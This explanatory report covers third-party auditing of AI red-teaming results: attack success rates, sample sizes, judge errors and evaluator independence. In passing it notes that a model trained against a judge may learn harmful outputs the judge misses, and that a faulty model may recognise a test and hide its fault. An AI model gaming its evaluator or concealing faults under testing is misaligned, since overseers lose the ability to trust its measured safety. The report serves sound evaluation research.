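# Third-Party Audits of AI Red-Teaming Results: Sample Sizes, Judge Errors and Evaluator Independence

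## What developers claim from red teaming and what an outside audit can test

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out whether it will behave harmfully. The attackers, who may be people or other AI models, usually send prompts meant to elicit something the system should refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A judge then decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, another language model or a simple rule, such as whether the response contains a certain phrase. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of individual attempts, that the judge marks as successful.

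Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of leading AI developers as using deep access to non-public information to rigorously verify, as a third party, their safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper uses "verify" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and a published attack success rate is one such claim.

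Suppose a developer reports that 10 of 1,000 attacks on its new model succeeded. Readers can conclude that an attacker has about a 1% chance of getting something harmful out of the model only if the judge is very accurate, the attacks resemble what real attackers would try, the tested model is the one on sale, and the count includes every attempt. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would count about ten "successes" even if the model never failed. It also matters how the developer spread the attempts. A thousand attempts could mean one attempt at each of 1,000 goals, or 50 attempts at each of 20 goals. With 20 goals, the same 1% success rate could mean that attackers reached 5% of their goals, if all ten successes were on one goal, or 50%, if they were on ten different goals.

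### Four claims that need different tests

Developers draw several kinds of conclusion from red teaming, and evidence that supports one of them may do little for another.

The example above is a claim about a rate, that attacks of a certain kind succeed about 1% of the time. The absolute number matters for this kind of claim, so any consistent error in the judge directly shifts the measured rate.

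A developer may instead claim a fall in the rate, say from 20 in 1,000 on the old version to 10 in 1,000 on the new one. Kaur takes a halving to be the most common reduction claimed in safety reports. A judge with the same error rates on both versions will usually make the measured difference smaller without reversing it, so this claim depends less on an accurate judge but more on an unchanged test. The goals, the number of attempts and the attackers' effort must all stay the same, and the new model's writing style must not change how often the judge makes mistakes. The developer also should not have trained the new version on the test prompts, because the rate would then drop even if the model had not become harder to attack in general.

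A clean result is a test in which the judge scored no attack as successful. According to Kaur, such a result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed the same test more often than a safe one. An unsafe model can still get a clean result if the attacks are weak, the judge misses successful attacks, or there are too few trials. Detecting rare harms takes a very large number of trials.

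The last claim is that a particular failure exists. No sample is needed, because a single reproducible response that experts agree is harmful proves the model can fail this way, although it does not show how often ordinary users or determined attackers would encounter the failure. Kaur notes that a clean result is weak evidence that the model cannot fail this way, since a finite test can hardly distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one. A developer who says it has repaired a known failure is therefore claiming that the failure is absent, which is harder to prove than that it exists.

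### What a success rate is an estimate of

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, give the fullest account of what these numbers mean. They use the statistical idea of an estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. As an analogy, they explain that three-year survival under a standard drug can't be meaningfully compared with two-year survival under a new one, however many patients took part in the trial, because the two figures estimate different things. They argue that comparisons like this are common in red teaming.

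To fix the estimand they specify a threat model with three parts. The success criterion, s, is the rule that a perfectly informed expert would apply to decide whether a response is a real failure. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what access and resources the attacker has, and which methods the test permits. In the simplest case the estimand is then

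α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ],

where P is a request drawn at random from the goal distribution and L(P) is the model's response to it. In an actual test the developer has neither s nor the whole distribution. A judge stands in for the criterion and a finite list of prompts stands in for the population, and either can be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that an earlier study had filed under forbidden political activities and compared them with the OpenAI policy in question. Compliance would clearly have broken the policy for one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model that answers such prompts gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

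They conclude that two rates are comparable when both estimate comparable quantities (they call this conceptual coherence) and each accurately measures its own quantity (measurement validity). Kaur similarly holds that a harm rate is a property of the combination of model, attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling, so a change in any of the last four can change the rate even when the model is unchanged.

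An auditor therefore needs all of this in writing. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tool access and test software, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Most of these describe the test conditions. For a red-teaming result, the auditor would also want the list of goals, the written success criterion and the counting rule. There is little official guidance. An international network on AI measurement has issued best practice for automated evaluations, but *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists red-team testing as outside its scope.

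### How the counting rule changes the number

The term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates mostly give the share of *goals* that attackers reached, and studies differ in how many tries a goal allows. The one-shot rate is the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds. The at-least-one-in-K rate is the chance that at least one of K attempts at the same goal succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the second quantity is

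1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 98%, so an attacker who gets 392 tries will almost certainly achieve a goal that looks well defended on a single try.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison. Huang and colleagues tested their attack method, Generation Exploitation, against an older one called GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 respectively. Generation Exploitation varies the settings with which the model picks its words. The researchers took eight responses from each of 49 settings, or 392 for each goal, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran a long optimisation of the prompt and then took one response. So 0.89 is in effect the rate of getting at least one success in 392 responses, while 0.31 is the rate of success with a single response. Generation Exploitation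 may still be the better method, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well plain repetition works as an attack. They took 160 prompts from another study and drew 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not very informative, and the model is long out of date. But for any system whose responses vary from one try to the next, more tries can raise the chance of at least one success.

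The 98% figure applies to a single goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt, but not necessarily to a set of goals whose average is 1%. If one goal in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the one-shot rate is 1%, and the at-least-one rate after 392 attempts at each goal is still 1%. If all 100 goals have a 1% chance each, it is 98%. Real sets of goals lie somewhere between, often with many goals near zero. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, explains that the average at-least-one rate over such goals climbs far more slowly with the number of attempts than the formula for a single goal would suggest. An auditor therefore needs the results for each goal, not just the average, to convert one kind of rate into the other.

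Which rule is appropriate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a service lets a user retry all day, the at-least-one rate at a realistic K better reflects the risk. The one-shot rate fits better if the attacker gets one chance, for example through a malicious e-mail that an AI assistant will read once. An auditor can insist that the developer name the rule and use the same one on both sides of any comparison. The developer also needs to define the rule, because labels can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used both for success by any of several attacks on a goal and for the score of the single best attack over all goals.

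### Four audit procedures

The easiest check for an auditor is to recompute the figure from the developer's logs. This catches arithmetic errors, goals counted twice, attempts missing from the denominator and a counting rule that differs from the stated one. It requires a record of every attempt with its goal, response and verdict, which auditors may not have. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logged data from earlier work was insufficient for the reanalysis. Recomputation also assumes that the verdicts and logs are accurate. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a preprint on auditing AI agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. Ordinary provider-controlled logs receive a 1 because the operator can rewrite them. They add that an authentic log may still be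 incomplete, so each record should show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the developer excluded. In red teaming, crashed runs and timed-out responses could easily be left out without being reported.

In re-scoring, a different judge scores the stored responses, preferably people working from a written criterion. Since the responses stay the same, any change in the result comes from the judging, so re-scoring is the most direct test of judge error. Its findings depend on which responses the developer kept. In the example of 10 successes in 1,000, an auditor who re-reads only the ten flagged responses can lower the count but not raise it. If 2% of the other 990 were real successes that the judge missed, the developer overlooked about 20, twice the number it reported. Re-scoring does not test the quality of the attacks.

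The auditor can also run the recorded attacks again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this replication testing in its report on third-party assessments. It says that replication often reveals errors in the original set-up, sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and effects of settings such as temperature (how random the model's choice of words is). Replication requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, which the Forum concedes is often difficult to achieve. Because responses vary, one failed re-run proves little. An attack that works once in 100 attempts will fail a single re-run 99 times out of 100, and attacks recorded because they succeeded once will tend to do worse the second time. A fair test therefore needs at least several re-runs per attack. Re-runs also test only the attacks the developer chose, so a model trained to refuse exactly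 those attacks will pass.

Only new attacks designed by the auditor can expose a weak search by the developer. They are the natural test of a clean result, which leaves hardly anything to recompute and no successful attack to repeat. The Forum warns that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and that even expert teams can miss new methods of attack. If the auditor's attacks succeed 5% of the time where the developer reported 1%, the developer's figure may still be a fair estimate for its own attacks and goals. The auditor has measured something different, and perhaps more relevant, and has shown that the 1% does not extend to better attackers. If the new attacks all fail, the auditor has a second clean result that could also be due to a weak search.

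### Three kinds of independence

People who call for independent audits usually mean that the auditor should be independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation (in-house), second-party evaluation (by contractors) and third-party evaluation (by independent outsiders). A firm that the developer hires is therefore a second party, although people often call it a third party. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. They propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors.

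Independence can also apply to the judge. Automated attack methods often use a search judge, whose scores guide the attacker towards better attacks or select the best response. A scoring judge produces the verdicts behind the published rate. Sometimes one model does both jobs, and a developer may also use it to train the target. A search that keeps whatever the judge scores highly may also keep responses that the judge scored highly by mistake, while a target trained to satisfy the judge may learn to produce harmful responses that the judge misses instead of avoiding harm. Whether a separate scoring judge fixes these problems has to be tested empirically, and hiring an outside auditor does not settle it.

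A second judge is less useful when it tends to make the same errors as the first. Two judges that each miss 10% of successful attacks will both miss the same attack 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second judge adds nothing. Measured panels of language models fall well short of independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. From that result, Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a correlation of roughly 0.44, at which the two judges in the example would both miss about 5% of successful attacks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model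 family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither panel was scoring attacks, so the figures may not carry over, but they are reason enough not to treat agreement between two models as confirmation.

An audit can have one of these kinds of independence and lack the others. An outside firm that re-scores the developer's responses with the developer's own judge model will reproduce most of that model's mistakes, whoever pays the firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who grade an audit by its weakest point, give a zero to the extreme case, in which a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the developer's own model on self-reported logs.

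## How many trials each claim needs

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that the judge never makes a mistake, so that chance is the only source of error, and that every attempt is an independent trial with the same probability p of success. The chance that all n attempts fail is then

(1 − p)^n.

If the true failure rate is 1%, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of producing no failures, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence of a lower rate. With 299 attempts, the chance falls just below 5%, and it is smaller still if the rate is higher. In this sense, 299 clean trials rule out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely a bad model was before the test. Ruling out a 0.1% rate at the same confidence takes 2,995 clean trials, and 299 trials have only a 26% chance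 of finding a failure that rare.

Solving for p instead of n gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate when none of n trials succeeds, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, has 520 prompts, and zero successes in 520 trials bounds the rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The rule gives 0.58% for 520 trials, but for only ten trials it gives 30%, compared with an exact bound of 26%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

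When a measured rate is above zero, its confidence interval extends both above and below it. If a developer counts 10 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the exact 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Narrowing it to 0.2 percentage points either side of 1% would take around 9,500 attempts.

More trials do not make up for unrepresentative prompts. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Still, 520 trials without a failure bound the failure rate only for prompts drawn from the same source.

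### How far a clean result should shift opinion

An upper bound of 0.57% might be reassuring or almost worthless, depending on which rates are plausible and which are tolerable. Kaur therefore also calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result from a model with an unacceptable rate p₁, divided by its probability from a model with an acceptable rate p₀:

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

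If Λ is 0.1, an acceptable model is ten times as likely as an unacceptable one to produce the clean result, so the odds that the model is unacceptable should fall by a factor of ten. Kaur's main examples set p₀ at half of p₁. If p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 0.5%, 520 clean trials give a Λ of 0.07, which is substantial evidence that the model is acceptable. If p₁ is 0.1% and p₀ is 0.05%, the same number of clean trials gives a Λ of 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

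To bring Λ down to a chosen threshold τ, an auditor needs about

n ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

clean trials. Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of a mistake. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the two kinds of model seemed equally likely before the test, τ should be 0.01. That takes 915 trials for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

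The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so any cap on trials implies a rate below which even a clean result cannot reach the threshold. With Kaur's assumed cap of 100,000 trials, that rate is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, even for a weak threshold of 0.5, which only halves the odds. Kaur argues that for any category of harm rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Nobody knows which categories these are, because the true rates for the most dangerous ones are largely unmeasured. The preprint has a single author, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check it by hand.

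The results depend on which two failure rates are compared, and comparing a rate with half of itself makes clean trials look like weak evidence. In AdvBench, 520 clean trials barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, but they favor 0.1% over 1% by a factor of about 110, so AdvBench is large enough for a decision between those last two rates. The boundary rate is less sensitive to the choice of pair, and only halves even if the acceptable model never fails. The upper bound doesn't depend on a pair, so zero failures in 520 trials still excludes rates above 0.57% at 95% confidence when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, though a bound that high is little help with a harm that matters at one in 10,000.

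Kaur also works out when a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If r is the ratio p₀/p₁, the two carry equal weight at roughly

p₁ = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

which comes to 0.13% for 520 trials and a halving. Below this rate the failure is the stronger evidence. At 0.1%, one failure raises the odds of the worse model by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.3. Above the crossing point the clean result is stronger, and Kaur stresses that at 1% it carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This is easy to misread, because at 1% both results favour the safer model. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is fewer than expected. One failure counts against the model only when p₁ is below about 0.27%, which leaves a narrow range, from 0.13% to 0.27%, in which a clean result outweighs a failure that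 points the other way. All of this concerns rates, not whether the failure exists at all.

### Detecting a difference between two models

Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes many more trials than showing that one model's rate is low, because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is smaller than either. The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, each model needs about

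n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials, where z_α and z_β are standard normal values set by the tolerated rate of false alarms and the desired power. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, this gives 3,679 trials per model. A two-sided test, which also looks for an increase, needs 4,670.

Kaur checked eight public test suites against the one-sided standard, and none reached 80% power. AdvBench had 23% power, so a developer who runs it on both versions will miss a real drop from 1% to 0.5% more than three-quarters of the time. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 19%. The largest suite, with 2,100 items, had 59%.

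Larger falls in the failure rate are easier to detect, but 1,000 trials per version may not be enough to confirm even a halving. If the old version fails 20 times in 1,000 and the new one 10 times, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from just below zero to about 2.1 percentage points. The improvement is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but narrowly misses in a two-sided one, so the auditor should ask whether the developer chose the test before seeing the data.

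The table shows how quickly the requirements grow as failures become rarer. All the figures assume independent trials.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result rules out this rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result cuts the odds of this rate, against half of it, by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The rate has halved from this level (trials per model, one-sided 5%, 80% power) | 3,679 | about 37,000 | about 371,000 |

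Using the same prompts on both models can reduce the last row considerably. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper on the statistics of model evaluation, recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt. The variance of the average difference is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n,

where A and B are the two models' scores on a prompt. The more the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the greater the saving. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

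For rare failures, the saving from pairing depends on how many failures the two models share. In the earlier example of a fall from 1% to 0.5%, pairing saves nothing if the failures overlap only by chance, and the auditor still needs 3,679 prompts. If half of the new model's failures are on prompts that the old model also failed, about 2,470 prompts are enough. If all of them are, about 1,230 are enough, although this approximation is rough because the result would depend on about six prompts. The overlap isn't known in advance, so an auditor could estimate it from a pilot run or assume that pairing will save nothing. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, with a power calculator that lets users set how strongly shared difficulty links the two models' results.

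The library also corrects for multiple comparisons. A developer who tests 20 harm categories at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect one apparent improvement even if nothing has changed. The correction has to cover all 20 categories, including any the developer chose not to report.

### Templates, repeats and the design effect

The calculations so far count every prompt as an independent trial. In practice, benchmark writers often take a template and produce many variants of it, and a model that refuses one variant is likely to refuse the next. Ten variants then tell the auditor less than ten unrelated prompts would. The usual correction is the design effect,

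1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Ten variants with a correlation of 0.1 give 1.9, so 1,000 such prompts carry about as much information on the average rate as 526 independent ones. With 25 variants the design effect is 3.4.

Kaur warns that dividing the sample by the design effect is only a rough guide when a test finds no failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate, is more exact. For example, a test might use 30 templates with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template. If the 300 prompts were independent, an AI model with a 1% failure rate would show no failures 5% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model, this happens 12% of the time, and reducing it to 5% takes 43 templates, or 430 prompts. The rough method gives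 about 570 prompts.

Auditors most need the correlation when a result is clean, but they cannot estimate it from that result because every response has the same verdict. They have to take the figure from an earlier model or another test, or assume a cautious upper limit.

Grouping can have a large effect in capability tests, where failures are common enough to measure it. Miller computed standard errors (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) for Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, a design effect of about nine. On another reading test, it made the standard error only 1.10 times as large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found this year that typical evaluation software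 reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated attempts at one goal are also a cluster. If a developer makes 50 attempts at each of 20 goals and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the 1,000 attempts are worth about 170 independent ones for estimating the average one-shot rate. Miller divides the variance into two parts, one from the choice of test questions and one from randomness in the model's answers. More attempts per question reduce only the second part. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of the original variance. An auditor estimating an average over many goals will therefore usually learn more from new goals than from extra attempts at old ones. Repeats are necessary for estimating how often at least one of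 K attempts succeeds. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance between questions.

### Prompts or responses

When a test samples several responses per prompt, the rate of harmful results can be calculated per prompt or per response, and the two rates support different claims. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that, on 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Calculated per prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses, which is what matters for the rate at which users receive them. If one bad response was enough to flag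 a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20, a per-response rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. Anthropic also noted in the card that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which suggests that harmful responses were concentrated on a few prompts.

Anthropic also claimed in its launch announcement, *Claude 2*, that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, on an internal set of harmful prompts that the company called large and representative. How convincing such a claim is depends on the number of prompts and how many were flagged. On a set of 328 prompts, a fall from eight flagged prompts to four would happen about one time in eight if the models were equally safe, assuming that the results are unpaired.

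The choice of unit can matter far more than it did for Claude 2. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no attack wording added. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, 74% produced at least one. Qwen 2.5 7B had the same 1.6% rate on single responses but reached only 64% with 10,000. The larger figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one in every 10,000 harmless responses would record failures for 63% of requests that drew only harmless responses.

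### Adaptive attackers

A skilled attacker reads each response before writing the next prompt, so the prompts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Kaur therefore treats the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. An attacker who fails after a hundred linked prompts has completed only one trial, which rules out only a success rate above 95%. If each prompt were counted as a separate trial, the same failure would appear to rule out any rate above 3%.

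Few developers could afford enough campaigns to get a low bound. Five clean campaigns rule out a success rate above 45%, and ruling out 10% takes 29. Campaigns can nevertheless be strong evidence if the auditor knows how often they succeed against other models. Write q₁ for the chance that a campaign succeeds against a faulty model and q₀ for the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after n clean campaigns is

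[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur gives an illustration with invented numbers, which are not presented as estimates for any real procedure. If a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of faulty models and 10% of acceptable ones, each campaign that fails to break a model divides the odds that the model is faulty by nine. Plain sampling would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together reduce the odds of a fault by less than one did before. An attack that breaks nearly every model may be an impressive demonstration, but a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

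To measure q₁, the auditor needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The auditor runs the same campaign against it, ideally with attackers who don't know which model they face, and counts how often they find the fault. Without the control, a clean result could mean that the attackers were not good enough. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the fault in them.

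The control needs enough trials too. If ten campaigns out of ten succeed against it, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 74%. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone must first establish that a comparison model is acceptable. Where that is impossible, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which is conservative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a related design for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. It combines known positive controls with a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it detects must be a false alarm.

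A positive control may also be easier to detect than the real target. A model that the developer deliberately made unsafe might fail openly, while a model that has the same fault but recognises the test could hide it. In that case the measured q₁ is too high, and the clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million clean trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly at Anthropic, proposes extrapolating from a smaller test instead. Each query has some probability of producing a harmful response, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. A query that produces a harmful response one time in a thousand will usually look safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability shows that it is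 closer to causing a failure than a query that does so one time in a billion.

The method concentrates on the most dangerous queries in the test. For each query with elicitation probability p, the researchers compute a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 100,000, say, should exceed, and hence a forecast for the worst query in a deployment of that size. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and holds under fairly general conditions if the sample reaches far enough into the tail. The forecast also requires the test queries and the deployment queries to come from the same distribution.

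Jones and colleagues tested the method with generated queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, on four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generation, including two base models. The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Some misses were much larger, and the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

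Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could read directly from the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 or 500 responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term, and the forecasts remained accurate. This version uses fewer queries but needs many responses to each. It also doesn't work if every query yields zero harmful responses in 100, because all the estimated probabilities are then zero and there is no line to fit.

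None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and the researchers did not study deployment queries that differ from the test queries. The second limit is a serious gap for red teaming, because attackers look for kinds of queries that the developer did not try. The researchers acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the forecast to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast understated the risk for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

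They trace errors of this kind to two assumptions: that the highest scores continue along a straight line, and that the test includes every kind of query found in deployment. If dangerous queries become more dangerous faster than the line predicts, the forecast will be too low. If some kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds, and a better curve won't help when the common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. That may be useful to a developer, but an auditor usually has to test the model as it is.

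Importance sampling can also estimate a rare probability directly, with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often produces harmful ones, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. On the requests they tested, the estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Kaur's boundary doesn't apply here because it is for independent trials on the model itself. However, the method estimates the risk for a given request, and someone still has to choose the requests. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

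Importance sampling can also go badly wrong when the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes, the few examples that turn up then receive enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep moving effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a similar splitting technique from physics and suggests feeding its estimates into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which would at least replace the forecasts' stand-in measures with probabilities of the behaviour itself. An outside auditor may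 not be able to use any of these methods without the developer's help, because importance sampling requires the exact probability of each response under both models, and the splitting methods require stopping a response partway and restarting it from there.

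## How to correct a success rate for judge errors

The sample sizes given so far assume a perfect judge. Real judges flag some harmless responses and miss some harmful ones. An auditor who knows how often each error occurs can correct the success rate with simple algebra. But when attacks succeed only about 1% of the time, it is hard to measure those error rates accurately enough for the correction to be useful.

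### The rate an imperfect judge reports

The judge's count includes the successful attacks that it catches and the failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

p = Se·α + (1 − Sp)(1 − α),

where Se is the judge's sensitivity, Sp is its specificity and 1 − Sp is its false-positive rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected reported success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The judge makes about as many mistakes on each system, but most are false alarms on the first and misses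 on the second. An auditor therefore needs both error rates for each system, not just the judge's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case from a study by Andriushchenko and others, in which two judges frequently mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one. This rarely happened with other models.

Whether the judge overstates or understates the rate depends on the rate itself. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is

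(1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)].

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks and misses 30% of successful ones, its errors cancel out on average when the true success rate is 3.2%. The judge overstates the success rate below that point and understates it above. If a new version of a model cut the true rate from 10% to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall on average from 7.9% to 1.3%, making a twentyfold reduction look sixfold.

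### Inverting the formula

Solving for the true rate gives

α = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

When the reported success rate is low, a small error in the judge's specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the judge reports a rate of 1% and has a sensitivity of 0.70. The corrected rate is 1.4% if the specificity is perfect and 0.72% if it is 0.995. At 0.99, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for the whole reported rate, and at 0.985 it is negative, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. With the specificity held at 0.995, varying the sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.80 only moves the corrected rate from 0.84% to 0.63%.

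The auditor therefore has to measure a very small false-positive rate very precisely. If the rate is near 0.5%, estimating it to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 3,000 human-labeled failed attacks. Few audits have the budget to label that many, and one that does might do better to have people score the attempts directly.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses at random. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator, so a weak judge makes the corrected rate unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that the corrected rate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

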